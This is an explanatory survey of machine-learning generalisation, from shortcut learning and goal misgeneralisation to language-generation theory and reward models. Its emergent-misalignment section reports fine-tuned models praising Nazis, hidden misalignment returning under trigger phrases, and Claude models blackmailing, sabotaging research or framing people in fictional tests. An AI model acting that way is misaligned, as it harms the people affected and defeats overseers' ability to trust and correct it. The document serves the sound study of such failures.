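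The two sides of this dispute are closer than they seem. Astra can't have memorised the solutions to hidden games, and to win in so few moves it had to infer each game's rules while playing. But training on similar games could have taught it which kinds of rules to expect, such as keys that rotate objects or guards that follow a route. A new game would then combine familiar parts in a new way, which is easier to work out than a new kind of part. People have a similar advantage from years of handling objects and, in many cases, playing games. It is unclear how Astra would do on a game whose parts are also unfamiliar. ARC Prize notes that even its hidden games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world.

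### When the training data are fully known

Researchers can determine what is new to a model by training a small one from scratch. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained such models in 2025 to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their models transformed short strings of letters using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The other moves every letter a fixed number of places along the string, with letters at the end returning to the front. If both numbers are one, ABCD becomes BCDE and then EBCD.

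Two operations can form four ordered pairs. Models tested on the pair they had trained on were always right. Models trained on the other three pairs, which included both operations in both positions, got only 0.01% of answers exactly right on the fourth. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on shorter and longer ones, often because they added or dropped letters to make the length four. Small changes to the prompt's format, such as extra symbols, also caused errors. The models' written steps often looked sensible even when the answer was wrong.

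Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a brittle product of the training distribution. That fairly describes their models, but three pairs of operations provide very little variety. The image models in the Visual Generative Lab needed training images of each shape in about six colours before they reliably drew new combinations. The line-fitting transformers needed thousands of training tasks before they stopped relying on the ones they had learned. The string experiment can't show what happens with that much variety, and commercial models train on vastly more. A little further training on the missing pair also fixed the failure, which suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

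In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the effect of variety by training a transformer on a long series of small puzzles with made-up words. One word might stand for a red dot and another for repeating something three times. The meanings changed from puzzle to puzzle, so the network had to infer them from the demonstrations instead of storing them in its parameters. On new puzzles, it gave the logically correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people. Its mistakes also tended to resemble human ones.

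The same method almost eliminated errors on a standard test of using a familiar verb in new combinations. But the network got every answer wrong on another part of that test, which requires longer outputs than any in training. Training on many different tasks had taught it to combine familiar parts, but not to continue a rule past the lengths it had practised. GPT-3's addition also failed on longer numbers.

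## When several rules fit the examples, which one does the network learn?

A network can fail because it has learned no general rule, as GPT-3 did on long sums. It can also fail by learning a rule that fits every training example but isn't the one its developers wanted, and applying it competently in new situations. This can happen even if every example is correct, because many rules fit any finite set of examples.

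### Equal scores, different rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model in which each infected person infects β people per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. Setting β = 1.2 and D = 1 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as does setting β = 0.25 and D = 20, so both fit the early counts equally well. But the epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected in the first case and about 48% in the second.

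The researchers found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but only 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Sethi and colleagues' arrow-drawing models, which also differed only in their seeds, varied even more outside their training range.

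To see what such models rely on, D'Amour and colleagues then trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's ratings. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Some versions therefore relied on gender much more than others, even though they all scored about the same on the standard test.

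### Shortcuts and the preference for simple rules

Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious lesion with surgical ink. D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on these marks. The marks would be missing if the network examined patients before a doctor did. This is an example of *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has little to do with the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues coined the term in 2020, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026).

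A network can't get the best possible held-out score without using the ink, because a doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. Developers can only fix this by changing the data. By contrast, the BERT versions scored about equally well whether or not they relied heavily on gender, so the random seed largely determined which kind developers got.

One proposed cause of shortcut learning is the preference for simple rules, which often helps networks generalise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. In their theory, a network chooses the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

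cost = length of the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example

The extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule does. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and three rules are available:

| What the rule uses | Length | Extra bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the background | 100 bits | 0.2 |
| The bird's body | 1,000 bits | 0.05 |
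| The body, plus subtle clues to where the photograph was taken | 10,000 bits | 0 |

With fewer than 6,000 examples, the network should use the background rule. Between 6,000 and 180,000, it should use the bird's body, which works anywhere. With even more examples, it should learn the clues to location, which may fail in a new place. More data can therefore remove one shortcut and later introduce another.

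Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. The networks classified each digit as above or below 5, and could use its shape, a colour that often matched the answer, or small watermarks that they would have to memorise. As the training set grew, the networks switched between these features as the theory predicted. The researchers controlled how complex and how predictive each feature was, but nobody knows these quantities for the features of ordinary photographs.

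Other evidence suggests that the preference for simplicity can change and doesn't fully explain which rule a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on findings that trace the preference largely to the activation function, the small formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Teney and colleagues used a program to search for better functions for each task. For classifying images, the search barely improved on ReLU. On 16 sets of tabular data, however, the new functions let networks learn more abrupt rules and catch up with decision trees, an older method that often beats neural networks. When several features of an image predicted the label, networks with different activation functions learned different features. The BERT experiment shows that the rule a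 network learns can vary even when the architecture stays the same.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with a practically endless supply of different levels. The agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which means getting past monsters and other obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

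When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that bumped into monsters would instead have failed through lack of skill.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

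Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. One part of the agent chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward will follow. The estimates were highest at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the estimates were highest just before the wall. The agent was therefore acting on the rule "go right", even though its estimates fit the rule "reach the wall".

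Sometimes the examples don't even imply a correct answer. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It favoured colour over shape, but nothing in its training had indicated which mattered.

The agent ran past the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But the amount of variation needed depends on the game. In a maze where the reward was always near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the reward's usual location until the region that could contain the reward was quite large.

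### Emergent misalignment in language models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much broader unintended rule in language models. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the problem.

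The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for acceptable conduct and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for conduct and at least 50 for coherence. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the misalignment rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

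They also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect, which seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

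Later tests complicate this comparison. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the data with legitimate requests. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% were misaligned when the researchers added phrases about preparing a class and legitimate purposes to the questions. The model trained on secure code had a rate near zero in both tests. Nadaf did not find the difference between the two kinds of request after fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the ordinary requests, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the legitimate ones.

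Training on 6,000 coding answers changed how the insecure-code model discussed history and medicine, and the CoinRun agent handled levels it had never seen. Both systems generalised broadly, but the rules that carried over were not the ones people wanted.

### Why does the model learn the broad rule?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) suggests that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, the model becomes more likely to write such code and the loss falls. But that character also lies and recommends crimes, so the model becomes more likely to do both.

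To test this, the OpenAI team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which responds strongly to speech by morally dubious characters, was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused broad misalignment, so the effect isn't specific to code.

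In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

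Nadaf looked for the malicious character before any fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. The difference in internal activity gave a few directions that represent recklessness. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning used these directions, but not that the model could have learned the narrow rule without them.

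Two other papers tested whether a model can learn the narrow task alone, with different results. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule but found no strong examples of models that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill, on average, before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. These results are compatible if models learn the narrow rule first and the broad rule then helps reduce the remaining loss.

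*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and notes that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how researchers measure the effect.

### Can more training reverse it?

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% in a model that had learned from insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the models in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also seemed to recover after a few good examples, and this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

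Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can also appear to have recovered when it has not. They asked the usual questions with and without a reminder of the bad training data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers:

| Training | Ordinary questions | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
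| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, though a small part of the problem remained. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have considered all three models safe.

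Every fish recipe in the dataset contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. This contrast taught the model when to misbehave but didn't limit how it misbehaved. The model also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, which has nothing to do with recipes. To teach a rule that covers only fish recipes, developers would probably also need examples of good conduct in other situations that involve fish or the sea.

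### Choosing more informative examples

The CoinRun results suggest that a few examples can be enough if they separate the intended rule from the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to find such examples automatically, using a program that favours training levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs to the reward's usual place has high regret on levels where the reward is somewhere else. In one maze game, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1% of the available levels distinguished it from the wrong one, while choosing levels at random required a larger share.

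This works because the game can calculate the reward for any level. No program can calculate how far an essay falls short of the best possible one, so developers of writing systems would have to estimate this regret or find informative examples by hand.

Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to choose between the rules. Their company's proprietary method used levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information, to produce two candidate goals. The person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the intended goal. After further training on that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. This takes very little human effort, but it only works if the intended goal is among the candidates.

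### Giving reasons along with the examples

If a model learns from what its examples imply about the assistant, developers may be able to change what it learns by explaining the behaviour in those examples. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad answers, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it after training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used a version of this in training its production models.

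Inoculation prompting greatly reduces misalignment in ordinary use, but the model still learns the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling a model trained this way "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and that "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could trigger it. Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem. In one test with GPT-4.1, repeating the training instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers after this kind of training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

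The example answers can also include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger dataset to about 1%.

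Another model was trained on conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct, which suggests that it had learned a more general rule.

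The content of the reasons mattered too. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The revision improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

Most of the earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests let the model use software tools. Making the training conversations more varied by adding descriptions of tools substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

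Training directly on situations like the test is riskier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training.

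## What can be proved about generating correct outputs from examples alone?

A learner may be able to produce correct new examples even if it never finds out which of the several rules that fit its data is right. Theorists study this with an idealised game in which the learner sees only valid examples.

A *language* in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences, though sets of integers make simpler examples. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, which can be infinitely long but must be *countable*, meaning each candidate has a numbered place in it. An adversary secretly picks one candidate and lists its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. The adversary never shows a string outside that language and never reveals whether the learner's answers are right.

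After each example, the learner has one of two tasks. In *identification*, it guesses which candidate is the true language. In *generation*, it outputs a string that should belong to the true language and that the adversary hasn't listed yet. It succeeds *in the limit* if all its answers are correct from some point on, even if it can't detect when it has reached that point.

### Why generation is easier than identification

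Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identification is impossible for many lists of candidates, even fairly simple ones. A slightly reduced version of a list from *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows why. For each i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the list has a candidate containing the integers from −i upward. One further candidate contains all the integers.

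The adversary starts by listing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it continued forever, the true language would be the integers from 0 upward, so a successful learner must name that candidate at some point. When it does, the adversary lists −1 and then resumes listing positive integers until the learner names the integers from −1 upward. Then it lists −2, and so on. If the learner fails to name the expected candidate at any stage, the adversary keeps listing positive integers and the learner never gets the answer right. If the learner always names it, the adversary ends up listing every integer, so the true language is all the integers and the learner has named a wrong candidate infinitely often.

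Generation from the same list is easy. Every candidate contains all the positive integers, so any positive integer the adversary hasn't listed is a valid answer.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of candidates. This is surprising because, for some lists, the learner can never be certain that an unseen output is valid. Suppose each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence, such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, plus any finite set of other integers. Everything the adversary has listed so far could belong to the finite set, so any unseen number could be invalid. But the learner can take the two largest numbers listed so far and add the gap between them to the larger one. This always gives a valid new number once the adversary has listed two members of the sequence that are larger than everything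 in the finite set.

### An algorithm for any list

Going down the list of candidate languages and keeping the first one that fits the examples fails if a larger language containing the true one comes earlier in the list. For example, if the first candidate is all the integers and the true language starts at −2, every example fits the first candidate. The learner never moves on, and it may output an incorrect number such as −50.

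Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm favours smaller languages. They call a candidate *critical* if it contains all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates, picks the last critical one and outputs an unseen member of it. Suppose the list starts with all the integers, followed by the integers from 0 upward, from −1 upward, from −2 upward and so on. If the true language is the integers from −2 upward, the game might begin like this:

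| Step | New example | Candidates considered that fit | Learner's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | All integers | All integers |
| 2 | −1 | All integers | All integers |
| 3 | 3 | All integers; from −1 upward | From −1 upward |
| 4 | −2 | All integers; from −2 upward | From −2 upward |

The learner may output an invalid number in the first two steps, but not afterwards. At step 5 it also considers the integers from −3 upward. This candidate fits the examples but isn't critical, because it isn't a subset of the integers from −2 upward.

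The proof for other lists works in the same way. If an earlier candidate does not contain the whole true language, the adversary eventually rules it out by listing a member it lacks. Only finitely many candidates come before the true language, so at some point all of these have been ruled out. The true language then lies inside every earlier candidate that still fits, which makes it critical for the rest of the game. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside the true language, so whatever the learner picks, its output is valid.

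The theorem gives no useful time bound. Charikar and Pabbaraju point out that an unhelpful order of examples can delay this algorithm for arbitrarily long. They found another algorithm that is guaranteed to work after a fixed number of different examples for each language, whatever their order, but that number is at least the language's position in the list. If the list contains all computer programs from shortest to longest, a language defined by a 1,000-bit program comes after about 2^1,000 others, so the guarantee would start after roughly 10^301 examples.

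The theorem proves that some procedure can generate correct outputs from examples alone, but a network trained by gradient descent may not follow any such procedure.

The list is essential. If any infinite set of integers could be the true language, the adversary could always choose numbers that neither side has mentioned, so that nothing the learner outputs ever belongs to the language. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, learning requires some restriction on the possible rules, and here the list provides it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied collections too large to list. A learner can generate from some of these only if it may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For others, no learner can be sure of producing even one valid string.

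### The cost in breadth

In the first example, a learner that outputs only positive integers never makes an error, but it misses every negative number, even if the true language contains all of them. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an English equivalent, a generator that repeats one short sentence, adding another "very" each time.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator that learns from random examples, rather than an adversary's list, can eventually produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones, which they call generating with *breadth*. They proved that breadth is impossible for every list of candidate languages that doesn't allow identification, provided that one can check whether the generator could output a given string, as one can with next-token predictors. If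 such a generator's possible outputs exactly matched the true language, comparing them with the candidates would identify that language, which Gold's result rules out.

Charikar and Pabbaraju proved a similar result for any generator under a weaker requirement. The examples stop at some point, and the generator must then produce everything still missing, with only finitely many errors. No generator can do this for the collection that contains the set of all integers and, for each i, the set of integers from −i upward. While the adversary lists the integers from −i upward, the generator can plan to output only finitely many numbers below −i, because those are errors if that set is the true language. Its plan therefore omits infinitely many negative numbers that it must produce if the true language is all the integers.

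Other lists allow the weaker kind of breadth but not identification. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and every set missing exactly one integer. The learner can output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which includes every member of the correct set and at most one integer outside it.

These theorems assume that every string is either valid or invalid, and they require a generator to be perfect on every candidate language. Allen-Zhu and Li's small transformers came close to both validity and breadth on their invented grammars. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a few invalid strings are enough to fail the theoretical test. For faces and essays, it is unclear what passing the test would mean, since people disagree about which ones are good.

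Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that breadth is possible for every countable list if the learner sees invalid strings labelled as such. In the integer example, learning that −7 is invalid leaves only seven candidates. They suggest that feedback after a language model's main training could help because it also marks some outputs as bad.

### How much of the language can a valid generator cover?

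Since full breadth is often impossible, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed measuring partial coverage. They rank the strings of the true language by importance and measure the share of the first n that the generator outputs before the adversary lists them. The *lower density* is the share the generator can guarantee as n grows. According to Cai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Wei first achieved a lower density of 1/8 for every countable list, and later 1/2.

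No deterministic learner can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the true language, because the adversary can keep listing the most important string that neither side has mentioned. If the adversary must fix the order of its strings in advance, a learner that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which Cai and colleagues proved is the best possible.

Their deterministic algorithm is a version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's that considers more candidates only after its pick has stayed the same for a long time, and these waiting times grow exponentially. When an example rules out the current pick, the learner could not have output that string first. The long waits make these missed strings too rare to affect the density.

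The density of 1/2 counts outputs over the whole infinite game, so it is compatible with the results on breadth. When the adversary lists −1,000, the learner can safely output any unseen number above it. The learner can therefore cover half the negative numbers over time, although at any given moment it cannot safely go much below the examples it has seen. A language model receives no further examples after its training ends, so the results on breadth describe its situation better.

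A generator can have high density and still leave large gaps. For example, if it omits the k numbers just after each 2^k, it covers almost all numbers, but its gaps keep getting longer. In language, if similar strings are placed close together, such a gap could be a missing topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measured coverage in every large region. They proved that for some countable lists of languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

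In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the same researchers worked out the best possible local coverage for each language when the strings lie along a line. This value can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list of possible languages, and one generator achieves the best value for every language in the list. When strings have two or more coordinates, as they do in the internal descriptions that language models use, a generator that achieves the best value for one language may have to fall short of the best value for another, so its designer has to choose which possible languages matter most.

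### Learning with little memory

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm uses all the examples so far. In *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) asked what a learner can do if it remembers only the current example. Such a learner can't safely output a single string, because the adversary may already have given that string as an example. But if the learner can answer with an infinite set of valid strings, and no example comes up infinitely often, generation is still possible for every countable list. For example, if each set on the list consists of the integers from −i upward for some i, the learner can respond to −5 with all the integers above −5.

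Limited memory does much more damage to breadth. For countable lists in general, the learner can't guarantee any positive density. For a list of k candidates, the best it can guarantee is that its answer covers this share of the true language at infinitely many steps:

1 / C(k − 1, ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 11 candidates, the share is 1/252, or about 0.4%. Remembering the last million examples doesn't improve this worst case, because the adversary can put a million uninformative examples between any two informative ones. Letting the learner choose which examples to keep does help. With 11 candidates, keeping four examples raises the guarantee to at least 1/20, and keeping nine raises it to 100%.

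### Why error-free training data can still lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied errors with probabilities instead of an adversary. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into V valid and E invalid ones, and assume that the training data contain only valid strings. They then use the language model as a classifier. In the test, half the strings come from the training distribution and half are invalid strings chosen at random. A string counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The inequality is

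rate of invalid outputs ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof splits twice the misclassification rate into two shares. The first is the share of invalid strings above the threshold. The model produces each of these with probability above 1/E, so this share is at most the model's probability of producing one of them. The second is the share of the training distribution below the threshold, which differs by δ from the model's probability of producing a string below the threshold. Such a string is either invalid or one of at most V valid strings, each with probability at most 1/E, so the model's probability of producing one is at most V/E plus its probability of producing an invalid string below the threshold. Adding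 the bounds on the two shares gives the inequality.

Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data, and gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. One answer is valid and the other 364 are invalid. Each answer's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, or 50% of the whole. Since δ is zero, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

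For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This share is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact absent from the training data. If it is 20%, one would expect the model to be wrong at least about 20% of the time. But the full theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink slowly as the number of training examples grows. For the same 20% share, and if δ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

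The inequality is most useful when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. For a true-or-false question, V/E is 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple-choice questions. When the request is for a poem, nobody can count the valid and invalid answers, or even agree on which are valid.

The inequality also requires δ to be small, so the model must be well calibrated in this limited sense. Kalai and colleagues argue that next-token training tends to keep δ small, because if the strings above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, the model could reduce its loss by rescaling their probabilities. But further training can change the calibration. A system that looks up known answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large δ, so errors are not inevitable for every language model. Kalai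 and colleagues think errors persist partly because common tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Does a learner have to be right every time?

A model can have a low average error without having learned the rule. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares low average error with *exact learning*, which requires the right answer for every possible input. The paper considers linear rules, which give a yes-or-no answer for a string of d binary digits by comparing a weighted sum of the digits with a threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about d² random examples are enough to bring the average error below 1/d, but exact learning can take about 2^d examples. For d = 100, these figures are roughly 10,000 and 10^30.

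In one example, the input is 100 binary digits, read as two 50-digit numbers. One rule answers yes if the first number is larger than the second, and the other also answers yes if they are equal. Two random numbers of this length are equal about once in 10^15 pairs, and until an equal pair comes up, the training examples fit both rules. A learner that chooses the wrong rule will almost never make a mistake on random pairs. But people often compare equal prices or scores, so the same mistake could be common in use.

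György and colleagues conclude that researchers who want reliable deductive reasoning should aim for exact learning instead of good average performance. Their basic theorem shows only that every learner fails on at least one of the possible rules, so a learner with the right inductive bias could still choose the true one. They argue that common training methods treat certain rules symmetrically, for example by having no preference between yes and no, and prove similar bounds for such methods.

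The huge numbers also depend on the examples being random. György and colleagues show that one standard learning method can learn any linear rule on d binary digits exactly from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, or 202 when d = 100. But choosing them requires a teacher who already knows the rule, and the same examples may not work for a neural network.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) agree that a model needs an exact rule to be reliable beyond its training data, but argue that training can be approximate as long as the model ends up applying one. A small network they trained to trace a circle drew a shape with 12 corners, whose radius was wrong by up to 0.08. A system that used training to find the formula for a circle could apply it without such errors. But separating the search for a rule from its use doesn't reduce the number of random examples needed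 to tell "larger" from "larger or equal".

György and colleagues demand that a system be right on new inputs regardless of where they come from, but only for tasks such as deduction, where clear rules determine the right answer. They consider this impossible in general when only data define the task, as in recognising images or speech.

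## Can a learned judge stand in for the missing quality criterion?

A generator that matched its training distribution exactly would write essays of the same average quality as the ones it learned from. Users usually want better essays, but nobody can write a program that recognises them. Developers therefore train a second network on people's judgements and use its scores as the reward. But in some tasks, a generator can produce better work than its examples without any judge.

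### When imitation beats the examples

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on text records of games from a free chess website. The transformers saw the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, where a transformer almost always plays its most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500.

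They could do this because weak players make different mistakes but often agree on good moves. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten mistakes. A network that samples from these probabilities plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time, as if the players had voted.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary for the network to outperform the best player in their idealised setting, where each player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. At a temperature of 1, the network's average result equals the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. In the chess games, a strong chess program estimated that lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain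 came from large improvements in a few positions.

Voting fails when the players share a mistake. If 60% of them make the same mistake in a position, a network at low temperature makes it every time. This may be why the third network did no better than its 1500-rated players. The researchers found less variety in the moves of stronger players, and suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They also stress that cancelling errors does not show that a network can find solutions beyond any human expert.

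Sampling text at a low temperature would remove a rare misspelling like "cofee". But good writers don't agree on the next word of a story the way good players agree on a move, so the most common choice is often a cliché. To produce a better plot than most of the examples have, a generator needs information about which plots are better.

### Training a judge on people's choices

People find it easier to compare two answers than to give each one a mark, so developers usually collect comparisons. A reward model for text is typically a language model modified to output a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. It learns from the same Bradley-Terry formula that arenas use to rate models, here applied to individual answers:

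P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the network assigned to the answer the person chose. If the network gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if they choose A and 1.31 if they choose B. Training adjusts the network so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Since the network computes the score from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

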